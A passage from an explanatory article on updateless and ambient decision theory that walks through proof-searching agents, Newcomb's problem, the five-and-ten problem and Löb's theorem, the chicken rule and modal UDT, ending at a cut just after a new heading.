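UDT1 can get stuck in coordination traps like the one with the red and green buttons, which would give it a reason to turn itself into UDT1.1. A second theorem rules out these traps by assuming that whenever another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as its own. The paper calls this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

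Their most informative theorem replaces it with five narrower assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't force further modifications.
- Making a modification is worth the same as pretending to make it, if the agent would respond in the new way anyway.
- The agent is certain that it will choose by UDT1's rule, though it needn't know which actions the rule will select.
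- It is certain that the best response to one observation, judged alone, is also part of the best pair of responses to two.
- When it supposes only that it will make the best choice, it expects at least as much utility as it would from the best specific action.

The proof compares a modification that forces a later choice with leaving that choice alone. By the second assumption, forcing a response is worth no more than giving it voluntarily, which is worth no more than the best available pair of responses. The agent already expects its own rule to produce its part of that pair, so it gains nothing by forcing the choice.

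Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on self-modification is severe, and that the agent needs a probability distribution that can assign probabilities to statements about itself. They also think the last assumption in the list is rather strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

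## How does ambient decision theory use proof?

An agent has to work out what each output or policy it compares would lead to. In UDT the mathematical intuition module does this, but Dai never explained how. McAllister notes that the theory doesn't specify how much of the world programs' source code the module can examine. Ambient decision theory (ADT) replaces the module with a search for formal proofs. A programmer could write out the resulting algorithm in full, and in simple problems one can prove in advance what it will choose.

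### Slepnev's algorithm

*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) describes a deterministic world that contains a deterministic agent. Both are programs, `world()` and `agent()`, which Nesov later borrowed for his versions of Newcomb's problem. The agent has the source code of both and has to make `world()` return as high a utility as possible. Its programmer doesn't know which world program the agent will face, so the same agent code has to work for many of them.

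The agent goes through these steps:

1. It checks every possible proof, up to a fixed maximum length, in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic. This is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and logicians know how to translate statements about programs into its language.
2. Whenever a proof ends in a statement of the form "`agent()` = *a* implies `world()` = *u*", it adds the pair (*a*, *u*) to a list.
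3. When it has checked all the proofs, it finds the highest *u* on the list and returns the *a* that goes with it.

Slepnev suggested that the agent could return zero or act at random if the list is empty. The action *a* can also be a whole policy.

The agent always stops, even when it meets a copy of itself, because it only checks proofs, and there are finitely many proofs below any given length. One reader worried that the two copies would have to simulate each other forever, but the agent never runs `world()` or starts a second run of itself.

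### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, `agent()` returns 1 to take only Box B and 2 to take both boxes. To find out what follows from each action, the agent supposes that `agent()` returns it and works through the code of `world()`:

| Supposition | Box B | Added from Box A | Statement proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| `agent()` = 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 | `agent()` = 1 implies `world()` = 1,000,000 |
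| `agent()` = 2 | 0 | 1,000 | `agent()` = 2 implies `world()` = 1,000 |

The highest utility on the list is 1,000,000, so the agent returns 1, and the world program returns 1,000,000.

Both proofs use only the code of `world()` and treat `agent()` as an unknown number that appears in two places and must be the same in both. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, points out that the two statements hold for any program `agent()` that always finishes and returns 1 or 2. Leaving out the agent's code keeps the proofs short. That code searches through an enormous number of proofs, and a proof that traced every step of the search would be far too long for the agent to find.

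The list might contain other statements, so it isn't obvious that the agent will act on these two. Suppose the agent also found a proof that `agent()` = 2 implies `world()` = 1,000,000,000. This would be the highest utility on the list, so the agent would return 2. The world program would then return 1,000, and Peano arithmetic would have proved a false statement. If Peano arithmetic is sound, no such proof exists.

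The same argument works for any entry at the top of the list. The agent returns the action in that entry, which makes the "if" part true. A sound system proves only true statements, so the world program must then return the utility in that entry. In Newcomb's problem, if the length limit is high enough for the agent to find the proof about one-boxing, the utility in the top entry is at least 1,000,000. `world()` returns that much only when `agent()` returns 1, so the agent takes one box.

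### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

When both players in a prisoner's dilemma run the same program, the world program for either of them is:

```
world():
    return payoff(agent(), agent())
```

The first call to `agent()` in `world()` gives the player's own move, and the second gives the opponent's. If `agent()` returns "cooperate", both players cooperate and the payoff is 2. If it returns "defect", both defect and the payoff is 1. The agent proves both statements from the code of `world()` and cooperates.

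The payoffs for a lone defector and a lone cooperator never appear in these proofs, because they would require `agent()` to return two different values. The link between the two moves follows from the code, so Slepnev's agent doesn't need an instruction to treat them as linked.

The world program might instead call `agent1()` and `agent2()`, two copies of the same code under different names. The agent then has to prove that they return the same value before it can draw the same conclusions. When a commenter asked how the agent would know that the players are identical, Slepnev answered that it has to be able to derive this by inspecting the whole program, which he acknowledged is a very strong condition.

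*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) explains that the aim of this roundabout method is to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction. If the world's result depends only on what the agent returns, searching for proofs about simpler programs that each produce one possible action would also give correct payoffs. Slepnev conceded that his algorithm adds little to substituting each action for the calls to `agent()`, except when the world program contains a program equivalent to the agent, such as `agent2()` in Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem.

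Slepnev's method depends heavily on the symmetry of the game. He thought that even a slight change to one player's payoffs would put the agents "back to square one", because each would need to prove how a different program would choose. His earlier post *AI cooperation in practice*, published under the username Cousin it, gave a way for two different programs to cooperate, but those programs look for a proof that their moves match and don't compare utilities.

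### Why the untaken action seems to have consequences

An agent that takes one box has proved that two-boxing leads to 1,000. But its code never returns 2, so in standard logic the claim that two-boxing leads to 2,000 is equally true, and the agent might have proved that too.

The algorithm normally prevents the agent from proving conflicting payoffs for the same action. If the agent had proofs that two-boxing leads both to 1,000 and to 2,000, it could derive a contradiction from "`agent()` = 2". Anything follows from a contradiction, so a few more lines would prove that two-boxing leads to 1,000,000,000. The agent would then take both boxes, and Peano arithmetic would again have proved something false. Two-boxing therefore appears to the agent to have one definite result, as if "`agent()` = 2" described a possible world. The extra lines must fit within the length limit, so a false payoff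 could get onto the list if its proof were only just short enough. It could not be the highest entry, so it would not change the decision.

For the same reason, the agent normally can't prove what it will do. If it proved that it would return 1, it could then refute "`agent()` = 2", prove that two-boxing leads to a billion, and return 2 instead. Will Sawin noted in a comment on Nesov's post that the agent could prove its action if the proof were so close to the maximum length that the agent had no room to extend it.

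One of Slepnev's readers wondered why the agent couldn't follow the short argument that it takes one box, conclude that it would not return 2, and get into trouble. It can't because the argument assumes that Peano arithmetic is sound, and the agent doesn't have that assumption as an axiom. Nor can the agent prove it, since Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove even its own consistency, let alone its soundness. People can use the assumption to reason about the agent, and so can a program with stronger axioms.

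The agent can still prove conditional statements, which are all it needs. In a prisoner's dilemma, Nesov wants the agent to be unable to prove "the first player cooperates" while it is choosing. But it must still be able to prove "if the first player cooperates, so does the second", because otherwise the players have no reason to cooperate.

### Moral arguments

Nesov's agent takes an action when it finds a moral argument for it, such as the two conditionals in Newcomb's problem, because its program is written to do so. One reader of his post thought that the argument works through an axiom from which the agent deduces "`agent()` = 1", but Nesov replied that no axiom is involved.

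A commenter on Slepnev's post included an axiom stating, roughly, that if one action implies a higher utility than another, the agent does not take the other. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can use this axiom to prove that it doesn't take both boxes. But then "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets 1,000,000,000" is also true, because its "if" part is false. Applying the axiom again, the agent can prove that it doesn't take one box either, so its axioms are inconsistent. Nesov concluded that the rule connecting arguments to actions has to stay out of the theory in which the agent looks for those arguments.

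A moral argument guarantees an outcome only for the action the agent takes. Another commenter imagined that the search finds two statements, that action 1 leads to 5 and that action 2 leads to 1,000. The agent will return 2 and receive 1,000. The argument for the algorithm doesn't establish that the agent *would have* received 5 by returning 1, and the commenter doubted that this claim had any clear meaning beyond the fact that the search found such a proof.

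Slepnev's title refers to the problem of explaining what it means to say that a deterministic program "could" do something it doesn't do. His answer is that the program reasons about that action without being able to refute it. He thought this worked only for an agent's reasoning about itself. If one agent reasons about another in the same way, "it will fail miserably". The first agent may be able to prove what the second will do, and can then prove anything about the alternatives. It also can't make a statement about the second agent true by acting on that statement.

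### Preference as a definition of utility

The agent never runs the world program, so it only needs to be able to reason about a definition of the program's result. Nesov concluded that this definition need not be a program. In a comment on Slepnev's post, he described the world program as a prototype of an agent's preference, and he soon developed this idea further.

Nesov started with a formal theory, such as Peano arithmetic or a theory of sets, and added two symbols. *A* stands for the action the agent actually takes, and *U* for the utility that actually results. The axioms for *A* describe the agent's program, or define its output in some equivalent way. The axioms for *U* can describe a world program, or define *U* in terms of an infinite set or any other mathematical structure. Moral arguments now have the form "*A* = *a* implies *U* = *u*", and the agent chooses among them as before.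 He calls the axioms that define *U* the agent's *preference*.

Economists usually mean something else by this word, a ranking of all the outcomes that might occur. Nesov's agent starts without a list of possible outcomes. It has a definition of one quantity, the utility of the actual world, and has to work out for itself how that quantity depends on its action. What it is looking for is a function F that meets two conditions:

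- It can prove that F(*A*) = *U*.
- For each possible action *a*, it can prove what number F(*a*) is.

In Newcomb's problem, F(1) is 1,000,000 and F(2) is 1,000. Nesov calls F a utility function, but the agent derives it from the axioms instead of receiving it from the programmer. The second condition rules out the function that equals *U* for every action, which trivially meets the first condition but is useless because the agent doesn't know what number *U* is. Two functions that meet both conditions must give the same value for any possible action, because otherwise that action would have contradictory consequences.

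How the axioms define *U* matters more than its value. When the agent takes one box, *U* is 1,000,000. A programmer could have defined *U* as 1,000,000 directly, but then the agent would find that every action leads to that number and would have nothing to control. Under the original definition, the number depends on the agent's choice. The LessWrong Wiki likewise says that ADT emphasizes the agent's control over which mathematical structure a fixed definition defines.

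Slepnev's slides, *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, give a tiny example without programs. Someone offers the agent chocolate if it says yes. One arithmetical sentence is true if the agent says yes, and another is true if it gets the chocolate. Slepnev defines the first sentence to be true exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that saying yes leads to chocolate. The offer makes this trivial to prove, so the agent says yes and gets the chocolate.

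Suppose instead that the chocolate is the reward for saying no. A proof that saying yes leads to chocolate would then also prove that the agent does not say yes. But if such a proof existed, the agent would say yes, and Peano arithmetic could prove that too, so Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, therefore, no such proof exists, and the agent says no and again gets the chocolate.

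Axioms can also define utilities that no program could finish calculating. In the comments on *Another attempt to explain UDT*, Slepnev described a choice between an action that pays $5 and one that pays $10, with an extra $1 in either case if anyone ever proves Peano arithmetic inconsistent. A program that added up the winnings might have to wait forever for that proof. Slepnev's algorithm can't choose the $10 action, because it looks for exact utilities. Nesov proposed letting the agent act on more general arguments. It could then choose the second action by proving that the utility is 10 or 11 after that action and only 5 or 6 after the first.

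Another commenter found a case where these sets overlap. The first action now pays $5, plus $6 if anyone ever proves P ≠ NP, a statement from computer science that most experts believed to be true. The second pays $10, plus $5 if anyone ever proves P = NP. The possible utilities are 5 or 11 for the first action and 10 or 15 for the second. Someone confident that a proof of P ≠ NP will appear should choose the first action and expect $11 instead of $10. To reach that conclusion, the agent needs a way to judge how likely an unproved statement is, which the intuition module was supposed to provide.

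### What the method gains and what it assumes

Proof at least protects the agent from being misled by a module that assigns high probability only to true statements. A commenter on Slepnev's post gave an example in which the world program returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The module assigns 99% probability to "action 1 leads to 1" and to "action 2 leads to 5". An agent that trusts the module will take action 2 and get 5 instead of 1,000. Both statements are then true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1. Slepnev's agent would also have found the easy proof that action 1 leads to 1,000, and would have taken action 1.

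This protection works only if the agent knows its world completely. Slepnev's slides require both the agent and the universe to be deterministic, with full descriptions available to the agent. The agent can still handle chance events if it knows their probabilities. In the slides' version of the absent-minded driver, she gets home only by continuing at the first junction and leaving at the second, and she can toss a coin at each. There are four equally likely pairs of tosses, and the agent looks for the policy that provably gets her home in the most cases. Continuing on heads and leaving on tails works in one case out of four, as does the reverse, while always doing the same thing never works.

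Unknown facts are much harder to include. One commenter suggested letting the agent prove statements of the form "if X is true and I take action *a*, the utility is *u*", and giving more weight to shorter assumptions X. Slepnev pointed out that X could be "false". The agent can prove any utility from this very short assumption, so the method fails.

The world's result must also depend only on what the agent returns. If `world()` depended on the agent's source code or running time, it could penalise any particular design, and no agent could do well in every world. Benson-Tilsen states this assumption explicitly and also requires the world to be transparent, meaning the formal system can prove the true result of each action.

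A proof may exist but take too long to find. If the formal language has 50 symbols, there are about 8 × 10¹⁶⁹ strings of 100 symbols to check, and a fully formal proof about even a short program could be much longer than 100 symbols. Slepnev called the method "completely impractical" and suggested that a more realistic agent might listen to proofs, for example by reading books on game theory, instead of finding them all itself. He was trying to define a correct decision, not to build an efficient program.

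The length limit is harder to justify, because it affects the definition as well as the running time. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, calls it a "magic constant" that can't be derived from the world program alone. Suppose the limit allows the proof about two-boxing, but the proof about one-boxing is one line too long. The agent's list then contains only two-boxing, so the agent takes both boxes. Someone who already knows how long the necessary proofs are can set the limit high enough, as Nesov does for Newcomb's problem, but that person has more or less solved the problem for the agent. A commenter on Nesov's post added that the limit is part of the agent's code, so raising it could lengthen the proofs it is meant to allow. This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, where the proofs don't depend on that code. Without a limit, the agent must decide when to stop searching,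 and it may stop at a spurious proof before it finds the one it needs.

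## How can an agent's own proofs mislead it?

A spurious proof is a valid proof that an action leads to a bad result, a conclusion that holds only because the agent never takes that action. Such proofs can't hurt Slepnev's 2010 agent if its list of proved results also contains the true result of the best action, because the agent always gets the highest utility on its list. But an agent that acts on the first useful proof it finds can choose $5 over $10 because it has correctly proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing.

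### Löb's theorem

The trap relies on a theorem about provability that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. A proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) is a finite string of symbols, and one can encode any such string as a number. PA can therefore express "P is provable in PA" as a statement about numbers. Löb's theorem applies to any sentence P:

*If PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P.*

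Anyone who trusts PA accepts "if P is provable in PA, then P" for every sentence P. By Löb's theorem, however, PA itself proves this statement only for sentences P that it can also prove. Levine (2026) stresses in *Math for AI safety* that the theorem applies only when PA proves the statement, and our own confidence in PA is not enough.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose PA proves "if P is provable, then P", and add the axiom "P is false" to PA. The enlarged system proves that P is not provable in PA. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because adding "P is false" causes a contradiction only if PA proves P. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, so PA proves P.

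### Choosing $5 over $10

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, apply the theorem to an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. In simplified notation, the programs are:

```
world():
    return 5 if agent() is 5
    return 10 if agent() is 10

agent():
    look for proofs of statements of this form, where x and y are 0, 5 or 10:
        "agent() = 5 implies world() = x, and agent() = 10 implies world() = y"
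    if there is a proof with x greater than y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

This looks sensible, since the agent takes the $5 only if it can prove that the $5 is better. But if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. Let P be the statement "`agent()` = 5 implies `world()` = 5, and `agent()` = 10 implies `world()` = 0". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable.
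2. The agent's search will then find a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, so `agent()` returns 5.
3. Since `agent()` returns 5, `world()` returns 5, and the first half of P is true.
4. Since `agent()` does not return 10, the second half of P is also true, because its "if" part is false.
5. Steps 1 to 4 use only the code of the two programs, so PA can carry them out. PA therefore proves "if P is provable, then P".
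6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

P has a valid proof, and it is true because the agent acts on it. Searching longer doesn't help, since an agent that stops its search early takes the $10 by default.

Applying Löb's theorem to a program with limited time requires a version for proofs below a given length, which Andrew Critch derived in 2019. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses this version to show that certain programs cooperate, and weakens one of Critch's assumptions about how efficiently a system can check its own proofs. Nobody has worked out in general how long the resulting proofs have to be, which Levine lists as an open problem. The agent should therefore switch from $10 to $5 once its search limit is high enough, but there is no formula for that limit.

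### Does the agent find the bad proof first?

The LessWrong post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to step 2. An agent that stops at the first informative proof might find one that favours the $10 before it reaches the proof of P. Step 2 requires PA to prove that no such proof comes earlier, which it generally can't do. The post concludes that the argument works only for an odd agent that looks specifically for reasons to take the $5.

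The agent above is unusual because it ignores proofs that favour the $10, so no competing proof can stop it from reaching P. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making $10 the default and $5 the action that needs a proof. A fairer agent would look for any proof about the payoffs and take the action that proof favours, so its choice would depend on the order of its search.

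Benson-Tilsen derives the $5 choice for an agent of this fairer kind and notes that the derivation needs information about the search order. If it worked for any order, the same derivation with the bills swapped would prove that the agent takes the $10, which would be a contradiction.

Trying short proofs first is a natural order, and it works well in this example because the payoffs of $5 and $10 can be read directly from the code of `world()`. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that a spurious proof can also be short, and that it doesn't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. In a complicated enough world, the spurious proof may be shorter than the proof of the actual payoffs.

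Making the agent uncertain doesn't reliably help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can reason the same way within that 95%. A designer can also make the agent act randomly now and then, at moments it can't predict, so that over many similar choices it learns what each bill is worth. But it then learns what happens when it acts *unpredictably*. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a candidate for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read her source code. A random theft might benefit her because the interviewer can't foresee it, but the interviewer wouldn't hire her if she had a policy of stealing.

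People seem to manage without any of this. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may reach the absurd conclusion that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This does no harm, because she still takes the $10. The formal agent's beliefs about the action it won't take are equally absurd, but that action is the better one.

### A malicious supplier of proofs

Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for updateless decision theory, and Nesov and orthonormal asked for a formal example. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a LessWrong post from March 2012, provides one in which the agent doesn't search for proofs at all. Another program, Q, supplies a proof, and the agent only checks it:

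```
world():
    return 5 if agent(Q()) is 1, otherwise 10

agent(proof):
    if proof is a valid proof, for some action a and utility u, that
        "agent(Q()) = a implies world() = u,
         and any other output implies world() is at most u":
        return a
    otherwise, choose in some other way
```

The proof has to refer to Q because it can't quote itself in full, which would make it longer than itself.

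Let X be the statement "`agent(Q())` = 1 implies `world()` = 5, and any other output implies `world()` is at most 5". Q searches all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns that proof. If X is provable, the agent receives a valid proof of X and returns 1. The world program then returns 5, so the first half of X is true, and the second half is true because the agent gave no other output. PA can therefore prove that X is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem PA proves X. The agent returns 1 and gets 5, although any other output would give it 10.

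The agent checked every step, and the proof was valid. But whoever chooses which valid proofs the agent sees can also choose its action, so Dai's mathematical intuition module needs to do more than avoid false statements.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a programmer adds a long calculation to the branch of `world()` that returns 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best has to include the steps of that calculation, but the spurious proof for action 1 can leave them out. A module that starts with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs could then pick action 1. If the long branch returned 0, the same module might choose correctly for a spurious reason, and testing it on that world would not reveal the fault.

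### The chicken rule

Slepnev had already published a fix in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, based on an idea of Nesov's. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any program will ever stop. A program that searches for a proof stops only if the proof exists, so the agent can use the oracle to check whether a statement is provable in a formal system S, such as PA. This removes the arbitrary limit on proof length, but no real computer can contain such a device.

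The agent follows three steps:

1. If S proves that `agent()` does not return *a*, for some action *a*, return *a* immediately.
2. For each action *a*, find a utility *u* such that S proves "`agent()` = *a* implies `world()` = *u*". If there is no such utility for some action, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found.

Slepnev calls the first step playing "chicken with the universe". If S proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent takes that action, which makes the proved statement false. If S is sound, it never proves such a statement, so the agent never has to act on this rule.

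Slepnev uses two lemmas to show that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. As before, the agent returns 1 to take only Box B and 2 to take both.

*Lemma 1.* S proves that `agent()` = 1 implies `world()` = 1,000,000, and that `agent()` = 2 implies `world()` = 1,000. Both statements follow from the code of `world()` alone.

*Lemma 2.* S proves no other utility for either action. Suppose it also proved that `agent()` = 1 implies `world()` = 42. By Lemma 1, returning 1 would then imply two different results, so S would prove that `agent()` does not return 1. The agent would then return 1 in step 1, so S would have proved something false, which can't happen if S is sound.

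The agent therefore finds exactly one utility for each action, 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both, and takes one box. The same argument gives the right answer for the two bills. S proves that taking the $5 bill leads to 5 and taking the $10 bill leads to 10. If S also proved that taking the $10 bill leads to 0, it would prove that the agent doesn't take that bill, and the chicken rule would make the agent take it.

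### Why consistency is not enough

Slepnev first wrote that breaking Lemma 2 would make S inconsistent, then changed this to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. The difference affects what the agent does. Suppose S is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". By Gödel's theorem, S is consistent if PA is. But S proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that every statement is provable.

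Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem applies the chicken rule to action 1 first. S proves that the statement "`agent()` does not return 1" is provable, in which case the rule makes the agent return 1. S therefore proves that the agent returns 1 and not 2. But S is consistent, so when the agent queries the oracle about whether S rules out action 1, the answer is no. The agent then queries it about action 2, and the answer is yes, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

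Like the 2010 agent, this one can't prove that its system is sound, and Slepnev confirmed in the comments that S can't prove Lemma 2.

### In what sense is the result optimal?

In a deterministic world, it is hard to say what makes an action best, because the agent never takes the others. Slepnev defines the best action relative to a formal system S, and the agent takes an action if S proves it is optimal. This works because S can't prove which actions the agent won't take, so each action has one definite utility in S.

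One commenter at first thought that this solved a long-standing problem, since it gives a consistent theory of what would follow from each possible action. The commenter then found it less impressive, because one could get similar theories by replacing the agent with an equivalent program too complicated for S to analyse. But one would first have to find every place in the world that depends on the agent, which is most of the original problem.

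Benson-Tilsen has a different reservation, that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

### Modal UDT

Later versions get the same protection without a separate chicken rule. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2017) restated the agent in provability logic, which has a symbol □ for "it is provable that". In the form that became known as *modal UDT*, the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through its actions in a fixed order and takes the first one that provably leads to that outcome. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes a default action.

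With the two bills, the agent starts with the outcome of $10:

| Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does PA prove that taking the $5 leads to $10? | No | Keep looking |
| Does PA prove that taking the $10 leads to $10? | Yes | Take the $10 |

If the first answer were yes, the agent would take the $5 and get $5, and PA would have proved something false. The agent never checks whether taking the $10 leads to nothing, because it stops before reaching that outcome.

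The chicken rule is still implicit, as Demski noted in the comments. If PA proved that the agent didn't take some action, it would also prove that this action led to the best outcome, and the agent would want to take it.

Fallenstein pointed out that some spurious proofs remain. Suppose the agent asks about the $10 bill first. PA can then prove that the agent takes the $10, so it can also prove that taking the $5 leads to $10, or to anything else. These proofs are harmless because the agent already gets the best outcome. The correct claim is that the agent either gets the best outcome or finds no spurious proofs.

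Provability logic also makes these agents easier to study. As *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains, one can translate the agent's code into formulas that refer to the world only inside □, because the agent can reason about the world but can't run it. The world program can run the agent, so its formulas can refer to the agent's action directly. A theorem of provability logic then guarantees that the two sets of formulas together have exactly one solution, which an ordinary computer can find even though no computer could run the agent.

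### Is the chicken rule the only solution?

Benson-Tilsen considers an agent that has an oracle but no chicken rule. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible utilities in a fixed order and stores the first one that PA proves. It then takes the action with the highest stored utility. Benson-Tilsen shows that the agent's choice depends only on the true utility of each action and the utility at the top of each list.

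Suppose the list for the $5 bill starts with 5 and the list for the $10 bill starts with 0. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, it also proves that taking the $10 leads to 0. The agent then stores 0 for the $10 bill and 5 for the $5 bill, so it takes the $5. So if PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, the agent doesn't take it. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10.

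The agent avoids this if every list starts with the highest possible utility, or with infinity. An action that PA ruled out would then get the top score, which has the same effect as the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order guarantees the best result in every world. If the lists start lower, there is a world where another action yields more than the lowest starting value, and the agent never takes the action whose list starts with that value, however much utility it would yield.

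This argument extends beyond agents with lists to any agent that learns about the world only by asking whether PA proves that a given action leads to a given utility. The world must again be transparent, so that PA proves some utility for each action. In outline, suppose an agent would not take a certain action if it learned that PA proves it doesn't take that action. PA can derive this from the agent's code, so PA proves "if it is provable that the agent doesn't take this action, then the agent doesn't take it". By Löb's theorem, the agent doesn't take it.

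This reasoning doesn't depend on the action's utility, so it holds even if the action has a higher utility than all the others. An agent that does as well as possible in every simple transparent world must therefore apply the chicken rule to each action, then take the action with the highest provable utility. Only the order in which it checks the actions can vary. The proof assumes that the agent halts no matter what the oracle answers.

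### Worlds that are not transparent

The transparency condition rules out many interesting cases. Suppose action 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent and action 2 pays $10 if it isn't. PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove what either action pays. The agent with the explicit chicken rule gives up in step 2, and modal UDT takes its default action, which may be the wrong one.

A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested counting a utility as zero when the agent can't prove its value. Slepnev agreed that the agent would then always choose something, but didn't want to call that choice optimal. Worlds with unprovable utilities often come from games between players with different payoffs, and he still had no good way to handle those games.

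Even a trivial difference between two agents can keep them from cooperating. Suppose two agents with the chicken rule play the prisoner's dilemma. The first checks whether PA rules out defecting before it checks whether PA rules out cooperating, and the second checks in the opposite order. Each would cooperate with an exact copy of itself, but when they play each other, the first agent gives up.

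The explanation is again that PA can't prove its own consistency. Whatever it proves must therefore also hold in the imaginary case where PA is inconsistent and every statement is provable. In that case, both agents act on their first check, so the first defects and gets 3, while the second cooperates and gets 0. This limits what PA can prove about the real game:

- The only payoff PA could prove for the second agent's cooperation is 0. The second agent therefore doesn't cooperate, because it either finds defecting better or gives up.
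- The only payoff PA could prove for the first agent's defection is 3. If it did prove this, the first agent would either defect and really get 3, which is impossible unless the second cooperates, or give up for lack of a provable payoff for cooperating.

The first agent therefore gives up in either case. These agents run almost the same code and want to cooperate, but they can't use the logical connection between their choices.

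### Can proof length identify the real consequences?

The chicken rule blocks spurious proofs without explaining what makes them spurious. Some of Slepnev's readers suggested that "A implies B" might be spurious if the shortest way to prove it is to prove that A is false. Slepnev answered that one could defeat a test based on proof length by adjusting the formal system so that some proofs become longer than others.

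Scott Garrabrant later conjectured, roughly, that B is a genuine consequence of A if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not B". *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where this gives the wrong answer:

```
world():
    if agent() is 1: return 10 if PA is consistent, otherwise 0
    if agent() is 2: return 5

agent():
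    if PA proves "agent() = 1 implies world() = 10", return 1
    otherwise, return 2
```

PA proves that action 1 leads to 0, even though PA is consistent and the action ought to lead to 10. If the agent takes action 1, its search must have succeeded, so PA proves that action 1 leads to 10. PA can then also prove that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10, which happens only if PA is consistent. PA would therefore prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent, and the agent would get 0.

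The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. PA has a proof that action 1 leads to 0 and no proof that it doesn't, so 0 is the genuine consequence by Garrabrant's test. Limiting the length of the agent's search doesn't help. PA can then also prove that action 1 leads to 10, by tracing the agent's computation to show that it takes action 2. But this proof is long, while the proof that action 1 leads to 0 is still short.

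The post traces the error to the step from "the agent takes action 1" to "its search succeeded", because that step infers a cause from its effect. Yudkowsky's causal graphs avoid such steps by cutting the arrows into the node that the agent sets, but logic has no agreed equivalent. The Troll Bridge problem depends on a similar argument.

The chicken rule has the same weakness. Working out in S what an untaken action would lead to requires some case in which the agent takes it. In simple problems such as Newcomb's, the only such cases are ones where S is inconsistent and the agent is following the chicken rule. This doesn't matter when the payoffs don't depend on consistency, but here they do.

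### Problems built to defeat the agent

One can design a fair and simple world to defeat modal UDT. Suppose the world program has two buttons and computes which one modal UDT would press in this same situation. It pays $5 to any agent that presses that button and $10 to any agent that presses the other. The world is fair because the payoff depends only on which button an agent presses, but modal UDT always gets $5, while a program that always presses the other button gets $10. One can build a similar world for any decision procedure.

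Adding true axioms about the outcome of pressing each button would let modal UDT press the right one, because the world program would still be predicting the version without those axioms. But someone could then design a new world program that predicts the improved version.

A different program would have earned more, but modal UDT could not have earned more by choosing differently. If it had pressed the other button, the prediction would have changed too, and it would still have received $5. This therefore seems a weaker objection to modal UDT than its choice of $5 over $10, where a better choice was available.

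A different difficulty arises with two worlds, one that pays if PA proves that the agent presses the left button and one that pays if PA proves that it presses the right button. An agent that always presses the same button can win in one of these worlds, but no agent that learns about the world only by asking what is provable can win in both.

To win in both worlds, the agent would need PA to prove that the agent acts differently in them. But if PA were inconsistent, the answer to every question would be yes in both worlds, and the agent would act the same way. PA can prove this, so if it also proved that the agent acts differently, it could prove its own consistency.

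### Replacing the logical "if"

The simplest way to solve the five-and-ten problem is to substitute each action for the call to `agent()`, as one of Nesov's commenters suggested for Newcomb's problem. Neither substitution contradicts the agent's code, so there is nothing spurious to prove. But the method misses programs equivalent to `agent()`, such as `agent2()`. Demski and Garrabrant say that marking out a replaceable "agent" part of the world is "most of the work".

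Others would change the logic. A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argues that the problem comes only from using the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual one, and that it shouldn't be hard to find formal systems that avoid it. That is probably true for the example of the two bills. It is harder to find a system that also keeps the connections between an agent and its copies, which were the reason for using logical consequences.

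In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the 2025 framework for learning agents, an agent that considers an action to which its current policy gives zero probability infers that it must be in a different universe from the actual one, and evaluates the action there. Suppose an agent that always takes the $5 considers taking the $10. If the other universe has the same payoffs and differs only in the agent's policy, the agent expects $10 and has a reason to switch. It can't derive a payoff of $0 from a contradiction, because taking the $10 contradicts nothing in that universe.

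The framework therefore handles this case if someone specifies the alternative universe sensibly. If taking the $10 implied a universe where the bill was worthless, the agent would keep taking the $5. The framework's definition of equilibrium assumes a commonly agreed method for evaluating such alternatives, and the description must include the possible dependencies between agents and their environment. Slepnev's agent had to work out those dependencies from the code of its world alone.

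## How do probability and proof compare as guides to consequences?

When an agent can analyse its whole world, UDT's probabilities and ADT's proofs usually lead to the same choice. The choices can differ when the agent's payoff depends on a program it doesn't fully understand.

### A predictor the agent can't analyse

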